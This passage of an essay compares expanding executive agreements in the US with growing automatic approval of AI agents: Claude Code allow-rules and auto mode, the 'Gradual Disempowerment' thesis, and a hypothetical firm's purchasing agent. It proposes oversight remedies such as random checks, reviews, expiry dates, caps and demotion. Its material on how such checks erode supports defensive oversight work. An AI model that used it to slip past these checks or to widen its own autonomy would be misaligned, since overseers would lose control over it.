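Many executive agreements are routine, and voting on each would be a poor use of the Senate's time. The memos that Hathaway and colleagues obtained average about 200 a year, or four a week. Senators who had to vote on that many agreements would probably approve most of them unread.

Congress has also consented to many of these agreements in advance. *Laws as Treaties* describes a broad consensus among scholars that agreements based on an act of Congress can fully replace treaties. The US government defends nonbinding instruments as a way to cooperate with few formalities where legal obligations aren't necessary.

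Some critics of the current system also want to keep its flexibility. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2020) say they limited their proposals to disclosure after an agreement is made so as not to hamper negotiations. *The Case for Replacing Article II Treaties with Ex Post Congressional-Executive Agreements* (Hathaway 2008) had proposed a middle course, in which the president negotiates an agreement and majorities of both houses then approve it. The Cato Institute objects that disclosure cannot replace consent.

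The size of the lower tier is therefore weak evidence that something went wrong. The better criticism is that Congress relied on later reports as its main safeguard but didn't provide enough people to read them. It also considered each grant of authority separately, so it never voted on whether 90% of agreements should bypass the Senate.

### Standing permissions in Claude Code

A similar change took only months in Claude Code. Its users can write an allow-rule, which lets a type of command run without an approval prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created one for shell commands, and Anthropic found that the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

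Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. Each user made this choice separately, and it saved them some clicks.

Anthropic's default changed over the same period. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, users had to turn it on. *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing approval prompts "a safe default" and recommended using the new mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can't damage anything important. By the time auto mode became the default in August, the company advised personal review only for high-stakes changes to live systems. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the next week. OpenAI plans a similar change for purchases, with users approving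 limits in advance instead of each purchase.

The allow-rules accumulated without anyone looking at the total, whereas Anthropic changed the default deliberately and published its reasons. The main reason was that its classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Auto mode even adds a check for many of the people who had written the broadest allow-rules, because it suspends those rules.

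Anthropic also gave speed as a reason, reporting that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes. But anyone who simply keeps the new default hands over approval without weighing the evidence.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future through many reasonable handovers, without any AI seizing power.

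Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so people can influence them by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Competition speeds this up, because a company or country that keeps slower humans in charge may fall behind. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others. For example, a company that no longer depends on workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that workers oppose. The researchers conclude that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

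The argument is a forecast, and several of its steps could turn out to be wrong. Agents that serve people well might warn them about their loss of influence, and voters could pass laws while their votes still count. Letting packaging orders close automatically is also a much smaller change than the loss of political power.

Still, the same process can happen on a small scale inside a firm. The firm loses the buyers who used to negotiate with suppliers, and the suppliers learn to write offers that appeal to the agent. Bara adds that reviewers who stop doing a task themselves gradually get worse at spotting errors in it, usually without noticing.

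A router that sorts deals one at a time can't detect growth in the automatic tier's share of spending. It checks each deal's price, terms and counterparty, and these stay the same when that share rises from 29% to 40%. A rolling total helps only with deals that the firm has classed as related.

Checking whether each deal can be reversed also doesn't show how hard it would be to reverse the whole arrangement. By the last row of the table, people at the hypothetical firm approve only eight large contracts a month. At two hours each, these take 16 hours, so the firm might well cut its reviewers' time from 40 hours to 16. To return the medium and urgent contracts to human review, it would then need 35 hours, more than twice what it has, and people who still know how to judge those contracts.

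### When a wider limit is justified

A firm that never raised its limits would be ignoring good evidence from its own reviews. Suppose its reviewers check 1,200 random small orders in a year, would notice half of any bad ones, and find none. The firm can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of these orders are bad, instead of the 2% it had assumed. Using 0.5% in the threshold formula raises the limit from $10,000 to $40,000 if a review costs $100 and no losses can be recovered. Keeping the old limit would delay good deals and take reviewers' time away from million-dollar contracts.

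The evidence comes from $2,000 orders, but the firm would be applying it to deals up to 20 times as large. Larger contracts usually have more clauses, and a supplier has more to gain by hiding something in them. Bara's framework avoids this mistake by requiring a separate record for each type of task. An AI system starts as unproven on any type it hasn't done before, however capable it is in general.

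The firm also has to keep making random checks after it raises the limit, or its evidence will go out of date. Bara explains that this is difficult because checks become harder to justify as an AI system improves, even though people then rely on it more.

### Reviews, expiry dates and caps

A firm can detect gradual growth by reviewing all its automatic deals together, for example every quarter. The review should cover facts that no single deal reveals:

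- how the automatic tier's share of deals and spending has changed;
- which exceptions the firm has added, and who asked for them;
- how long it would take to leave each major supplier;
- how much data and exclusivity the agent has given away in total;
- whether anyone at the firm could still negotiate these deals.

Four hours a quarter would take about 3% of the reviewers' time. Bara would also have people periodically do each type of delegated task without AI, so that they keep the necessary skills.

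Congress has ordered a review of this kind for international agreements, with an audit every three years for nine years. In the first audit, GAO found that the State Department didn't track whether its own bureaus and other agencies submitted their agreements on time. The department accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations but rejected one to periodically ask agencies to confirm that they had submitted everything, and another on written procedures for publishing agreements. A firm's reviewers would need the authority to narrow a limit themselves, or the firm could reject their recommendations too.

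Another remedy is to give every limit an expiry date, so that it ends unless somebody argues for it again, rather than lasting until somebody objects. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 was still among the laws cited most often in the memos from 1989 to 2017. If the hypothetical firm's exemption for renewals lapsed after a year, those 45 deals a month would go back to a person for approval by default.

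Renewing a limit can become as routine as signing the eighteenth science agreement. The person who renews it should therefore see the past year's errors, and shouldn't be the manager whose deals the limit speeds up. The firm should also spread out the expiry dates so that reviewers don't get every type of deal back at once.

A cap on the automatic tier's total share limits its growth even when each exception seems sensible. With a cap of 25% of spending, the firm could not have exempted all its renewals. About 17 of the 45 each month would still have needed approval, which would take less than three hours in total. The 25% figure is arbitrary, but raising it requires someone to decide openly that the agent should control more of the firm's spending. The cap is worthless if the firm meets it by having people approve deals they haven't read.

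Firms also need a way to return deals to human approval after errors. Under Bara, an AI system needs three, five or eight satisfactory work cycles to move up, depending on the level, but it moves down immediately after a critical error or after two cycles in a row with too many smaller errors. Any team member can trigger a demotion without permission.

Demoting the agent after every error would be too strict. Even if the agent's error rate is exactly what the firm expects, the firm's 100 random monthly checks will find at least one bad order in about 63% of months.

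Late or missing reports need a consequence too. Congress has twice cut off funding for late-reported agreements, in 1988–89 and 2005–07, but the money became available again as soon as the report arrived. The Cato Institute suggests an automatic cut-off that stays in place until Congress votes to lift it. It also favours more "report-and-wait" laws, which require the executive branch to send Congress a proposed agreement some time before it takes effect, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* describes. A clearance period for an agent's deals would be similar.

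A firm that adopts these remedies may lose business to rivals that don't. A supplier with limited stock may prefer a buyer whose agent can commit on the spot, just as sellers of companies preferred bidders that didn't need a shareholder vote. The firm will then face pressure to raise its cap even if it has concluded from its own reviews that it shouldn't. A regulator could relieve that pressure by setting the same minimum requirements for every firm in the market.
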